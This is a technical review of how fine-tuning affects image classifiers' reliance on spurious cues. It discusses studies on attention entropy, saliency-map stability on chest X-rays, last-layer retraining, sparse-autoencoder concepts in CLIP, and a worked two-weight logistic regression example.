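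Whether the late layers broaden attention seems to depend on the task. In the version with 32-pixel patches, they did so in seven of the eight combinations of method and learning rate on EuroSAT and in none of the eight on Pets. Land use shows in the texture of a whole satellite image, while a pet's breed depends on one animal, so Xia predicted that attention would broaden on a dataset of textures and narrow on one of traffic signs, and tested both. The late layers broadened attention in seven of eight combinations for textures and none of eight for signs. This correct prediction is better evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards, but the contrast between EuroSAT and Pets was weaker with 16-pixel patches, where attention broadened in five of six combinations on EuroSAT and three of six on Pets.

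Changing only the learning rate can switch attention from broadening to narrowing on the same task. With full fine-tuning on EuroSAT, attention broadened by 1.53% at the follow-up's smallest learning rate and narrowed by 2.34% at its largest.

The size of the change in attention is also a poor guide to what else has changed. The follow-up measured how accurately CLIP could still classify everyday pictures after fine-tuning, without further training on them. In the EuroSAT runs that did best on validation pictures, full fine-tuning and LoRA changed entropy by almost the same amount (0.99% and 0.98%), but full fine-tuning kept 41.2% of this accuracy and LoRA kept 86.4%. The earlier study had found that runs with broader attention tended to keep more accuracy. Across all 48 main runs of the follow-up, the correlation between attention breadth and retained accuracy was only 0.36, compared with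 0.96 for a direct measure of how similar the features were to the original ones.

Neither study measured reliance on a spurious cue. Entropy can't show whether attention moved from background to object, because attention spread evenly over ten patches of cat has the same entropy as attention spread over ten patches of sofa. Xia treats attention as a description of the network's structure, not as a cause of its predictions. The results come from one family of models and short training runs, but they show that attention can change substantially for reasons unrelated to losing a shortcut.

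### Chest X-ray maps before and after full fine-tuning

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, tested whether saliency methods agree about how much a map changes during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three ImageNet-trained networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They trained only the head for the first ten passes through the data, then also trained layers of the encoder for the next ten. They compared maps from the eighth pass with maps from the nineteenth.

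A network's map can change simply because its answer changed, so Elangovan and Ting used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test pictures that all three networks classified correctly in both phases. They kept the part of each map above 0.2 and measured the overlap between the old and new regions (shared area divided by total area).

They did this with two relatives of GradCAM. LayerCAM weights every position by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ gives each feature one weight for the whole picture, calculated from higher-order gradients. The average overlaps were:

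| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable maps under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does under Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap is 0.720 by one method and 0.404 by the other. After full fine-tuning, InceptionV3's maps became very slightly more concentrated according to LayerCAM but more spread out according to Grad-CAM++. The fine-tuned networks all have an AUC above 0.99, so their accuracy doesn't reveal these differences.

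The overlap scores are harder to interpret than the ranking. A cut-off of 0.2 can keep a large region. Two unrelated maps that each cover 60% of a picture would overlap by about 0.43 on average. An overlap of 0.383 may therefore mean the maps have little in common, or that both regions are small and have moved slightly.

In a companion paper, *When Fine-Tuning Changes the Evidence* (2026), Elangovan and Ting call such changes "semantic drift" and suggest they may reflect a shift in the network's visual reasoning. But the position paper gives a reason for caution. If one method shows a large shift and another a small one for the same pair of networks, the maps alone can't show how much the reasoning changed. Testing that would require changing regions of the X-rays and comparing the predictions.

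Saliency maps also change when a network adapts to new, unlabeled images. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) compared maps of the same tissue image before and after adaptation and found that the regions highlighted for a ResNet-50 had split, shifted or expanded. Because the image was the same, differences in the tissue can't explain this, but adaptation may have changed the map more than the prediction.

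Other kinds of saliency map also give inconsistent results. Chapagai and colleagues compared GradCAM with LIME, which hides parts of a picture and records how the prediction changes, and SHAP, which compares the picture with a set of reference pictures. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. For a vision transformer, GradCAM's results correlated only weakly with those of LIME and SHAP (0.08 to 0.22), whose results correlated much better with each other (0.51 to 0.62).

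The study also tested whether sensible-looking maps go with correct answers. GradCAM maps for DenseNet-121 put about 1.6 times as much weight on the chest as an even spread would, whether the network had reported a real finding or a false one. On X-rays from two of the study's three sources, the maps separated right from wrong reports no better than chance. On X-rays from the third, the maps did better than chance (an AUC of 0.618) but worse than the network's own confidence (0.685). A map that lands on the object after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the network now recognises the object properly.

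### Attention to text in the corner of an X-ray

Hospitals often print text in the corner of an X-ray, and a network could use it as a shortcut if some hospitals see more sick patients than others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for attention heads that respond to such text. They searched the 144 heads of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet and found one, the tenth head in layer 8, that put 34.6% of its attention on a single X-ray patch containing text. If its attention had been spread evenly, that patch would have received 0.5%.

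They then ran the network on 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection. They counted the head as attending to the corner if the patches at the top left got more than twice as much attention, on average, as those in the centre. This happened in 123 X-rays (61.5%). To check whether the text was responsible, they filled the corner with texture resembling the surrounding tissue. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 X-rays. Attention to the lungs rose by about half on average in the 123 affected X-rays and hardly changed in the others.

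Full fine-tuning barely changed how often the head attended to the corner. After 15 passes with all layers training, it did so in 62.5% of the pictures, including 121 of the original 123. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that fine-tuning may have entrenched the behaviour, but the rise was only two pictures, and the average ratio of corner to centre attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2. They also fine-tuned on only 200 images, far fewer than a hospital would use.

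A head can attend to text without being part of a shortcut. This one already did so after ImageNet pretraining, before any training to diagnose disease. It seems to respond to strong local contrast, which printed letters provide. Its attention to text after fine-tuning may be a general response to contrast that the classifier ignores.

To test whether the head affects diagnoses, Muhumuza and Kalenzi set its output to zero in a different network, a ViT that somebody else had fine-tuned to sort chest X-rays into five classes. The prediction changed for 10 of the 200 images, 4.9% of those with corner attention and 5.2% of those without. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.340), so there was no sign that the head mattered more when text had drawn its attention. In a second classifier, removing the head changed only one prediction. Removing three heads at once from the first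 classifier changed about a tenth of the predictions, again with no clear difference between the groups (p = 0.532).

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores information about the text redundantly, so other parts make up for the missing heads. They argue that testing three heads rules out a weak signal as the explanation. But the result would be the same if none of the three heads contributed much to the network's use of text. They picked the other two because their attention was also unusually concentrated, and they don't report how strongly those two respond to text.

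The simpler explanation is that the head hardly matters for diagnosis. But only ten predictions changed, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and the 61.5% and 62.5% come from different checkpoints (saved versions of a network) than those used in the removal test. A more direct test would remove the text from the pictures and check whether the fine-tuned classifier's diagnoses change. Muhumuza and Kalenzi removed the text but measured only attention. Their experiment shows that attention to a cue can survive full fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the classifier relied on the cue, either before or after fine-tuning.

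### Saliency on cues that a network ignores

Saliency maps can also highlight unused cues, even though they are computed from a class score. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained some networks to rely on a cue and others not to, then compared their maps. In one experiment, they added a small text tag to the training pictures of a single class. They then added the tag to pictures that a network had put in other classes, and counted the network as relying on the tag if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the tagged class. For the comparison networks, fewer than 10% switched.

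They then compared each network's maps of tagged pictures with an ideal map that highlights nothing but the tag. A similarity of 1 would mean that the two were identical. None of the four methods was GradCAM, but all are common:

| Saliency method | Hand X-rays, relies on tag | Hand X-rays, ignores tag | Dog breeds, relies on tag | Dog breeds, ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
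| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On hand X-rays, the maps matched the tag better when the network relied on it. On dog images, the difference was small for three methods, and plain gradients matched the tag slightly better for the network that didn't rely on it. Some of the similarity may come from blank areas the maps share, so the scores don't measure exactly how bright the tag was in the maps. Still, Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can wrongly suggest that a network uses a cue. A map made before fine-tuning might therefore have highlighted snow that the network didn't use, in which case fine-tuning had no shortcut to remove.

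### How information about a cue spreads between positions

Dark regions of a map are as hard to interpret as bright ones, because information moves between positions as it passes through the network. By the last layers of a transformer, a token at the position of a bird can also hold information about the water around it, so a map that highlights the bird may partly be highlighting information about the water.

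Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tracked this layer by layer. They ran a network on a picture with a cue and on a matched picture without it, and kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the score of the predicted class. Then they measured two things at each layer. Locality is the share of the difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's own position. Withdrawability is how much of the cue's effect disappears if the numbers at that position are replaced with those from the run without the cue:

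withdrawability = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue)

Suppose the score for "ski" is 6 with snow and 3 without it. If replacing the snow positions in an early layer lowers the score to 3.3, it removes 2.7 of the 3 points that snow adds, so withdrawability is 0.9. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers the score only to 5.7, withdrawability is 0.1, because most of the snow's effect has moved to other positions by then.

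Wang and Lu tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a benchmark where both the background and a second object can serve as shortcuts. Locality fell before withdrawability in 79.6% to 88.5% of the pairs, depending on the network and dataset. In 86.2% to 93.1% of the pairs, withdrawability dropped and stayed low, which they call lock-in. Lock-in began at a median depth of between 57% and 66% of the way through the network.

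The paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, refers to removing a cue partway through the calculation. If the cue is missing from the picture itself, the network has no cue to spread.

Some lock-in is inevitable in a standard vision transformer because its head receives only the class token, so replacing patch tokens after the last layer can't change the score. The ResNet-50 results are more informative because that network averages over every position at the end. Wang and Lu still found lock-in for 90.8% of ResNet-50's pairs on Waterbirds and 86.2% on UrbanCars. On Waterbirds the cue is the whole background, so after lock-in most of the background's effect comes through the positions the bird occupies. GradCAM usually takes its features from the last layers, where a map can centre on the bird even when the classifier relies heavily on the water.

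Wang and Lu found further evidence that depth matters when they corrected the numbers at the cue's position in one layer at a time and measured worst-group accuracy. The best correction before lock-in beat the best one after it by 6.1 to 8.6 points. They turned this into a method that picks a layer for each picture, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 93.8%, averaged over the two networks. The user has to specify where the cue is, though, so the method wouldn't help with a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

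### Shortcuts that nobody knows to look for

If fine-tuning has replaced snow with another cue, such as skiers, a developer who checks the new maps only for snow may miss it.

Adebayo and colleagues studied this situation by comparing maps from the two kinds of network on pictures without the tag, which might well be the only pictures available to a user who doesn't know about it. They conclude that the maps gave no useful warning. For three of the four methods, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar (0.32 to 0.42), so the shortcut did change them. But the maps couldn't highlight a tag that wasn't in the picture, and a user would rarely have a network without the shortcut for comparison.

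*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from networks with and without a spurious cue, but reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues. The comparison could help a researcher choose between saliency methods, but it again requires both kinds of network.

Cues without a clear outline are even harder to detect with saliency maps. When Adebayo and colleagues blurred the backgrounds of one class's images, it was hard to tell from any of the four saliency methods that the network relied on the blur, even for somebody who knew about it. A brightly lit snow scene may provide similar cues, since its overall colour and contrast aren't confined to one spot that a map could highlight.

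They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who saw SmoothGrad maps and were warned about possible spurious cues, the median rating was 3 for both the classifier that relied on a spurious cue and the one that didn't. Among those who saw the maps without a warning, the medians were 3 for the faulty classifier and 4 for the other. Neither group clearly rejected the faulty classifier. The only group that did had both a warning and a different tool, which tests how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

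## Information a network holds and information it uses

A saliency map mixes the information in a network's features with how heavily the head weights that information, but researchers can test the two separately. To test whether the features encode a cue such as snow, they keep the encoder fixed and train a new head to recognise snow in pictures. To test whether the network relies on the cue, they change the snow and check whether the ski score changes.

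Suppose a head has only two features, one that is 1 when the picture contains skis and another that is 1 when it contains snow (the numbers are invented):

| Head | Weight of ski feature | Weight of snow feature | Score, skis on snow | Score, skis on grass | Effect of snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| After retraining | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Retraining removes all reliance on snow. But the snow feature is still 1 on every snowy picture, and a head that used only that feature would detect snow perfectly.

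Real features usually respond to a mixture of things. Suppose the first feature adds skis and snow together, so it is 2 for skis on snow and 1 for skis on grass, while the second still responds only to snow. Weights of 4 and 0 then give scores of 8 and 4, so the head relies on snow even though the snow feature has a weight of 0. Weights of 4 and −4 give both images a score of 4, so the head doesn't rely on snow even though the snow feature has a nonzero weight. When features are mixed, the weights of individual features don't show whether a head relies on a cue.

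### Retraining the head on balanced pictures

A network that misclassifies waterbirds in a forest may never have learned what waterbirds look like, or it may have learned this but given the forest more weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tested it on the original pictures and on the same birds against plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the original pictures and 93.7% on grey. When the training set contained no birds on mismatched backgrounds, the scores were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5% on grey, so the misleading backgrounds barely reduced the other networks' ability to recognise birds.

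The score for a whole picture was also close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone, much like the sums in the two-feature example.

If the features are good, a new head should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting, and Moayeri and colleagues used a version of it on *Hard ImageNet*. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the whole network on the training data in the ordinary way.
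2. Discard the head and take a balanced sample of held-out pictures, with every picture from the smallest group and equally many from each of the others.
3. Train a new head on the encoder's features for these pictures, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that pushes many of them to exactly zero.
4. Do this ten times with different balanced samples and average the weights.

The table compares the results with group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to reduce the loss on its worst group:

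| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then new head | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

The averages fall because they give most weight to the groups where the cue helps. The method also requires someone to know the cue and label it in the held-out pictures.

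A successful new head doesn't prove that the earlier training taught the network about the object. Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with a handwritten digit above an item of clothing, where the clothing determined the label and the digit was the spurious cue. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the network scored 0% on its worst group, but a new head could still recover the type of clothing from its features. A network trained on the digits alone did about as well with a new head, at 92.1%, so its features must have been general enough to tell clothes apart without having seen any. When even 1% of the training pictures were counterexamples, the new head did better than this control, which suggests that the network had learned something about clothes.

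They also narrowed a label set directly, by keeping the encoder of a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet labels and training a nine-way head on the ordinary ImageNet-9 pictures. This head classified 92% of objects correctly against black backgrounds and 86% against mismatched ones. Training the head on pictures with random backgrounds improved both scores, and mixing in ordinary pictures kept most of the head's accuracy on them. The encoder and the nine labels were the same each time, so the improvement came from the pictures used to train the head.

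### What determines the quality of the features

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used deep feature reweighting to measure how good a network's features are. They used the same procedure to replace the heads of differently trained networks, so any remaining differences in accuracy would mostly reflect the features.

On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% on the worst group and group DRO scored 90.6%. With new heads, ordinary training scored 91.1% and group DRO scored 90.0%. Across four image tasks and two text tasks, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had new heads. The specialised methods had mainly improved how the features were weighted.

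The same test helps explain the collapse that LaBonte and colleagues saw on CelebA when they trained class-balanced networks for too long. Izmailov and colleagues gave errors on the smaller class more weight and got a worst-group accuracy of 46% at the end of training and 77% when they stopped early. New heads raised these scores to 88% and 90%, so most of the damage from the longer training was in the head.

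The choice of starting network affected the features more. Among 78 networks fine-tuned on Waterbirds, those with higher average accuracy tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after getting a new head. A large ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 97.2% worst-group accuracy.

Much of this ability existed before fine-tuning. With a new head trained on balanced pictures, an ImageNet ResNet-50 whose encoder had never trained on Waterbirds scored 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after full fine-tuning. For the large ConvNeXt, the scores were 94% and 94.3%. But Waterbirds is an easy case, because ImageNet-22k has classes for many of the same birds. On CelebA, full fine-tuning improved the features of every network tested.

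Izmailov and colleagues also trained heads to predict the spurious cue. On Waterbirds, full fine-tuning had no consistent effect on how accurately a head could predict the background. On CelebA, gender became harder to predict from the features of many networks, even though it still helped predict the label in the training data. Yet none of the networks scored above 51% on its worst group before getting a new head. So full fine-tuning can weaken the encoding of a cue while the classifier still does badly on the counterexamples.

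### When features mix the object with the cue

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tried to remove the background from the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 without fine-tuning the encoder. An ordinary head on all the features had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2% on Waterbirds. Keeping only the 100 features that depended most on the bird's pixels, relative to the background's, raised it to 67.7%.

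Recombining the features worked better. A linear transformation, trained with labels for both bird and background, split the features into a part for the bird, a part for the background and a remainder. A head that used only the bird part scored 78.7%, or 81.7% after that part was reduced to its 20 main directions of variation. Deleting individual features didn't help with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, probably because its features mix birds and backgrounds more thoroughly.

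As a benchmark, Darbinyan and colleagues trained heads on images with balanced backgrounds, and these heads scored 82.9%. They call this an upper bound for their way of training a head. But a linear head can do better with a different training method, since Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.2%, also with a fixed ImageNet ResNet-50 encoder.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested deep feature reweighting on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch next to them, but none of the malignant ones did. To fill the missing group in the validation and test sets, Le and colleagues pasted patches into pictures of malignant lesions. The average accuracies over five runs were:

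| Group | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The paper focuses on malignant lesions without a patch, where the score rose by 21 points. But benign lesions without a patch then became the worst group, so the lowest group score rose by only 13 points.

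Le and colleagues also looked at activation maps for individual features. Some features with large weights in the new head responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch when one was present. They conclude that the new head is still susceptible to spurious correlations, but caution that activation maps can be inaccurate and that the result may not extend to other datasets. As the example with weights of 4 and −4 showed, a mixed feature can have a large weight without making the whole head rely on the cue.

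The group scores provide better evidence that patches still matter. With the new head, accuracy is higher for lesions with a patch than for those without, by 18 points for benign lesions and 13 points for malignant ones. A head that treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion would do worse on malignant lesions with patches than on those without. Perhaps the new head learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones, since every patch shown with a malignant lesion in its training sample was pasted.

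It's also unclear how much the patches contributed to the original problem. Before retraining, accuracy on malignant lesions was about the same with and without patches. The original training set had 7.5 benign pictures for every malignant one, while the balanced sample had equal numbers. That change alone would make the head predict "malignant" more often, and accuracy did rise on malignant lesions and fall on benign ones.

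### What happens to the classes left out of fine-tuning

If fine-tuning on fewer classes erased everything the network didn't need for them, it should also make the network worse at recognising the other classes. To test this, Mai and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs and fully fine-tuned it on drawings, sketches and other renditions of half the classes. The network kept its outputs for the other half, so they could test it on renditions of every class.

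Accuracy on the fine-tuned classes rose from 23.5% to 81.3%, while accuracy on the absent classes fell from 23.8% to 3.5%. Most of that fall came from the scale of the absent classes' scores rather than from the network forgetting those classes.

In an invented example, a network gives a sketch of a volcano scores of 5 for "volcano", 3 for "valley" and 2 for "ski". Fine-tuning without volcanoes or valleys lowers those two scores to 1 and −1 and raises "ski" to 4. The network now answers "ski", although it still scores "volcano" two points above "valley". Adding 4 to both the "volcano" and "valley" scores restores the right answer.

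The absent classes are never the correct answer during fine-tuning, so the training loss pushes all their scores down together at every step. Mai and colleagues found that the weights for these classes moved in very similar directions, which preserved most of the differences between them.

To correct for this, they added the same constant to the score of every absent class. They had two ways of choosing it without any pictures of those classes:

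| Network | Fine-tuned classes | Absent classes |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5% | 23.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3% | 3.5% |
| Constant from average score gaps | 80.3% | 30.5% |
| Constant from trial splits of the fine-tuned classes | 60.1% | 54.0% |

The first correction more than reversed the loss on the absent classes, while performance on the other classes fell by only one point. The second recovered much more, but performance on the other classes fell by 21 points.

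Mai and colleagues tested the features without the head by assigning each picture to the class whose average feature vector was closest. By this measure, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the absent classes from 32.5% to 50.5%, which showed that the features had improved. When they fixed the head and trained only the encoder, accuracy reached only 36.3%. They suggest that the head normally lowers the absent classes' scores, and that when it is fixed, the encoder has to distort its features to do so.

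This makes it less likely that narrowing a label set erases a cue from the features. For example, a network that can still recognise valleys after fine-tuning without them probably still encodes mountains, a spurious cue for "ski". If the fine-tuning pictures show skis in the mountains, the network is even less likely to lose that information.

But Mai and colleagues tested classes rather than spurious cues, and their fine-tuning introduced a new style of picture. Learning to recognize sketches of dogs may help a network recognize sketches of volcanoes, but fine-tuning to fewer labels on the original photographs offers no such benefit. The features also improved less when the network was fine-tuned on few classes or on closely related ones, such as only dogs. Adam, a common alternative to the standard training algorithm, did noticeably worse when its settings were badly chosen.

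### Reusing concepts when CLIP adapts to a task

A network can also adapt by connecting its existing features to different labels. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied this in CLIP in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express another network's features as a combination of a few units from a very large set. Ordinary features often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope each unit will respond to only one.

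Their autoencoder takes the 768 numbers that CLIP produces for each image patch in its second-to-last layer and turns them into 49,152 unit activations. It then tries to reconstruct the original numbers. For an input z and unit activations h, training minimises

loss = ‖reconstruction − z‖² + λ Σ |h|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity in the units, so most of them stay at zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Lim and colleagues interpreted units by looking at the pictures that activated them most. One unit responded to hens, another to nets and another to the printed word "milk".

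The units contain much of the information CLIP uses to classify pictures. When Lim and colleagues replaced the layer's output with the reconstruction, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 68.25% to 64.82%. Switching off the units most active for each class lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number at random.

They then examined an adaptation method called MaPLe. It leaves CLIP's original weights fixed and adds a few trainable tokens to the image and text encoders. For each class, they counted how many of the most active units stayed highly active, dropped out or newly appeared after adaptation:

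| Dataset | Active before and after | Dropped out | Newly active | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| Textures | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| EuroSAT | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Accuracy on flowers rose by 32 points, while the most active units stayed almost the same. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. The main exception is EuroSAT, the satellite dataset, with about four newly active units per class.

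MaPLe doesn't change CLIP's weights, so we should expect some of this stability, and full fine-tuning might change the concepts more. Lim and colleagues also didn't sort the units into core features and spurious cues. A method that connects the petal unit to "rose" could just as easily connect the net unit to "hen".

### How a head's weights move towards a cue

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, looked for such connections in the head's weights. CLIP represents pictures and words as vectors in the same space, so a head's weights for a class can start as the vector for the class name. Training on labelled pictures then changes these weights. If the weights for "fire truck" end up close to the vector for "firemen", pictures of firemen will get a high fire-truck score.

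Their method, BEE, trains a head on CLIP's fixed features, collects phrases from automatic captions of the training pictures and removes those that describe one of the classes. It then scores each remaining phrase c for each class k:

score(k, c) = w_k · e_c − the smallest w_j · e_c over all classes j

Here w_k is the weight vector for class k after training and e_c is the vector for the phrase. A high score means the phrase fits class k much better than at least one other class. The method examines the weights rather than the network's mistakes, so it doesn't need counterexamples.

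Păduraru and colleagues tested some of the cues they had found by generating 1,000 pictures for each of several prompts. The ImageNet classifier correctly labelled every picture made from "a photo of a peafowl", but only 5.3% of those made from "firemen and a peafowl", and it labelled 93.4% of the latter "fire truck". The peafowl may be smaller or less visible in the second set, but that alone wouldn't explain why nearly all the errors were "fire truck".

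It's less clear how much fine-tuning contributed. CLIP learned from captions, so its vector for "fire truck" may have been close to its vector for "firemen" before fine-tuning. The score uses only the final weights, so it can't distinguish a cue that fine-tuning added from one that was already there. Comparing e_c with the change in w_k during fine-tuning would separate the two.

The score also depends on the comparison class. A summary on the group's bit-ml site subtracts the similarity to the closest other class instead of the most distant one. Suppose "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 to fire truck, 0.28 to ambulance and 0.05 to snorkel. The paper's formula gives fire truck 0.25 and ambulance 0.23, so it flags both. The summary's formula gives 0.02 and −0.02. If a developer removes "ambulance", fire truck's score under the second formula rises to 0.25 even if its weights haven't changed.

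Păduraru and colleagues report that the cues they found persist under full fine-tuning and affect other networks. But BEE can only find cues that appear in captions, so it misses any that people can't see or wouldn't think to mention.

### Cues that people can't see

Cameras and image-processing software leave faint traces in the pixels. If sports photographs tend to come from different cameras than kitchen photographs, a network can use those traces as a cue. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured the encoding of those traces separately from their influence on predictions. To measure encoding, they trained a linear classifier to identify the camera or the processing settings from a network's features.

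To measure influence, they classified each test picture by its nearest neighbours in feature space. In one version, reference pictures of the correct class had the same JPEG compression settings as the test picture, while pictures of other classes had different settings. In the second version, they reversed this. If compression had no influence, accuracy would be the same in both versions. The test only measures how compression affects the distances between pictures, so a trained classification head might still ignore compression.

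They then varied how useful the cue was. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings, then recompressed a chosen share of its training pictures with that setting and the rest with random settings. ResNet-50s trained with a stronger link between class and compression encoded the settings more accurately, and the settings influenced their classifications more. With no link, a classifier could identify the settings only slightly better than chance. Networks trained with a strong link also became better at encoding resizing and camera make, although these had no added link to the labels.

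A longer label set doesn't necessarily protect against reliance on compression traces. The association between compression and labels is slightly stronger in ImageNet-21k than in ImageNet-1k (0.067 against 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1). Networks trained on the larger collection encoded the traces more accurately, and the traces affected their predictions more. The two collections also contain different pictures, so the labels may not be the cause.

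Stojnić and colleagues also measured how strongly ResNet-50 encodes processing settings at different depths. In an ordinary network, a classifier could identify the settings well from the early blocks but less well from the later ones. In a network trained with a strong link between class and compression, the classifier's accuracy kept rising towards the last blocks. A cue can therefore be weak in the final feature vector but still strong in earlier layers.

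### How a stored cue can come back into use

Suppose a developer has retrained a head so that the snow feature has zero weight for "ski", then trains it further on ordinary photographs. Pictures of skis on snow raise that weight again, and pictures of skis on grass don't lower it. Only snowy pictures of other classes lower it, so the weight can grow more easily if few other classes in the label set appear with snow.

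The usual penalty on squared weights also encourages the head to use snow. In the two-feature example, skis on snow score 4 whether the weights are 4 and 0 or 2 and 2, but the sum of the squared weights is 16 in the first case and 8 in the second. If nearly all the training pictures of skis contain snow, the penalty favours sharing the weight between the two features, so the head relies on snow again.

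Something similar seems to have happened with texture. ImageNet networks often recognise objects by their texture, so researchers test them on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The share of answers that follow the shape is called shape bias. Kirichenko and colleagues report a shape bias of 21.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and 34.7% for one trained on both ordinary pictures and versions with altered textures. A network of the second kind had a shape bias of 20.5% after fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet alone.

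The fine-tuned network was still more accurate than the ordinary one on ImageNet and on two collections of altered or unusual pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that it had kept better shape features but its head again gave more weight to texture. They also raised the ordinary network's shape bias to 34.0% by training only a new head on pictures with altered textures, so the weighting matters, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 65.1%.

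Removing a cue from the final feature vector would prevent a new head from using it as long as the encoder stayed fixed. Full fine-tuning might still recover the cue if earlier layers contained it, as those of an ordinary ResNet-50 contained the camera traces.

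## Why fine-tuning can leave a shortcut in place

Fine-tuning changes a weight only if the change lowers the loss on the target data. If a cue never appears in the target images, or if the network already labels them correctly while using it, removing the cue would lower the loss little or not at all, so fine-tuning can leave it in place. A classifier with only two weights can show how this works.

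### A classifier with two weights

Suppose a classifier has to tell skis from snorkels. Its core feature is +1 if the picture shows skis and −1 if it shows a snorkel, and its cue is +1 for snow and −1 for water. Logistic regression, the simplest classifier for two labels, computes

score = c × core feature + s × cue

where c is the core weight and s is the cue weight. The probability of "ski" is sigmoid(score), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Softmax gives the same probability for two classes whose scores differ by z.

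For skis on snow or a snorkel in water, the correct label leads by c + s. For a counterexample, such as a snorkel lying on snow, it leads by c − s. The loss is −log sigmoid(lead), and the size of its gradient is sigmoid(−lead), which is the probability of the wrong label. With a learning rate of 1, a step on one picture therefore changes s by

- +sigmoid(−(c + s)) if the cue agrees with the label,
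- −sigmoid(−(c − s)) if the cue disagrees with the label,
- 0 if the picture has neither snow nor water, so that the cue is 0.

If the cue always agrees with the label, every step raises s. If the cue is absent from the target data, s never changes. If the cue is uncorrelated with the label, half the pictures raise s and half lower it, and on average s shrinks at the rate

½ [sigmoid(−(c − s)) − sigmoid(−(c + s))]

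| Cue in the target data | Average change in s when c = 4, s = 2 | Average change in s when c = 8, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with the label | +0.0025 | +0.00005 |
| Agrees in 95% of pictures | −0.0036 | −0.00008 |
| Uncorrelated with the label | −0.058 | −0.0012 |
| Absent | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the core weight makes unlearning the shortcut about 48 times slower. With c = 8, the classifier already assigns 99.8% probability to a counterexample's correct label, so the loss is small and the classifier changes slowly.

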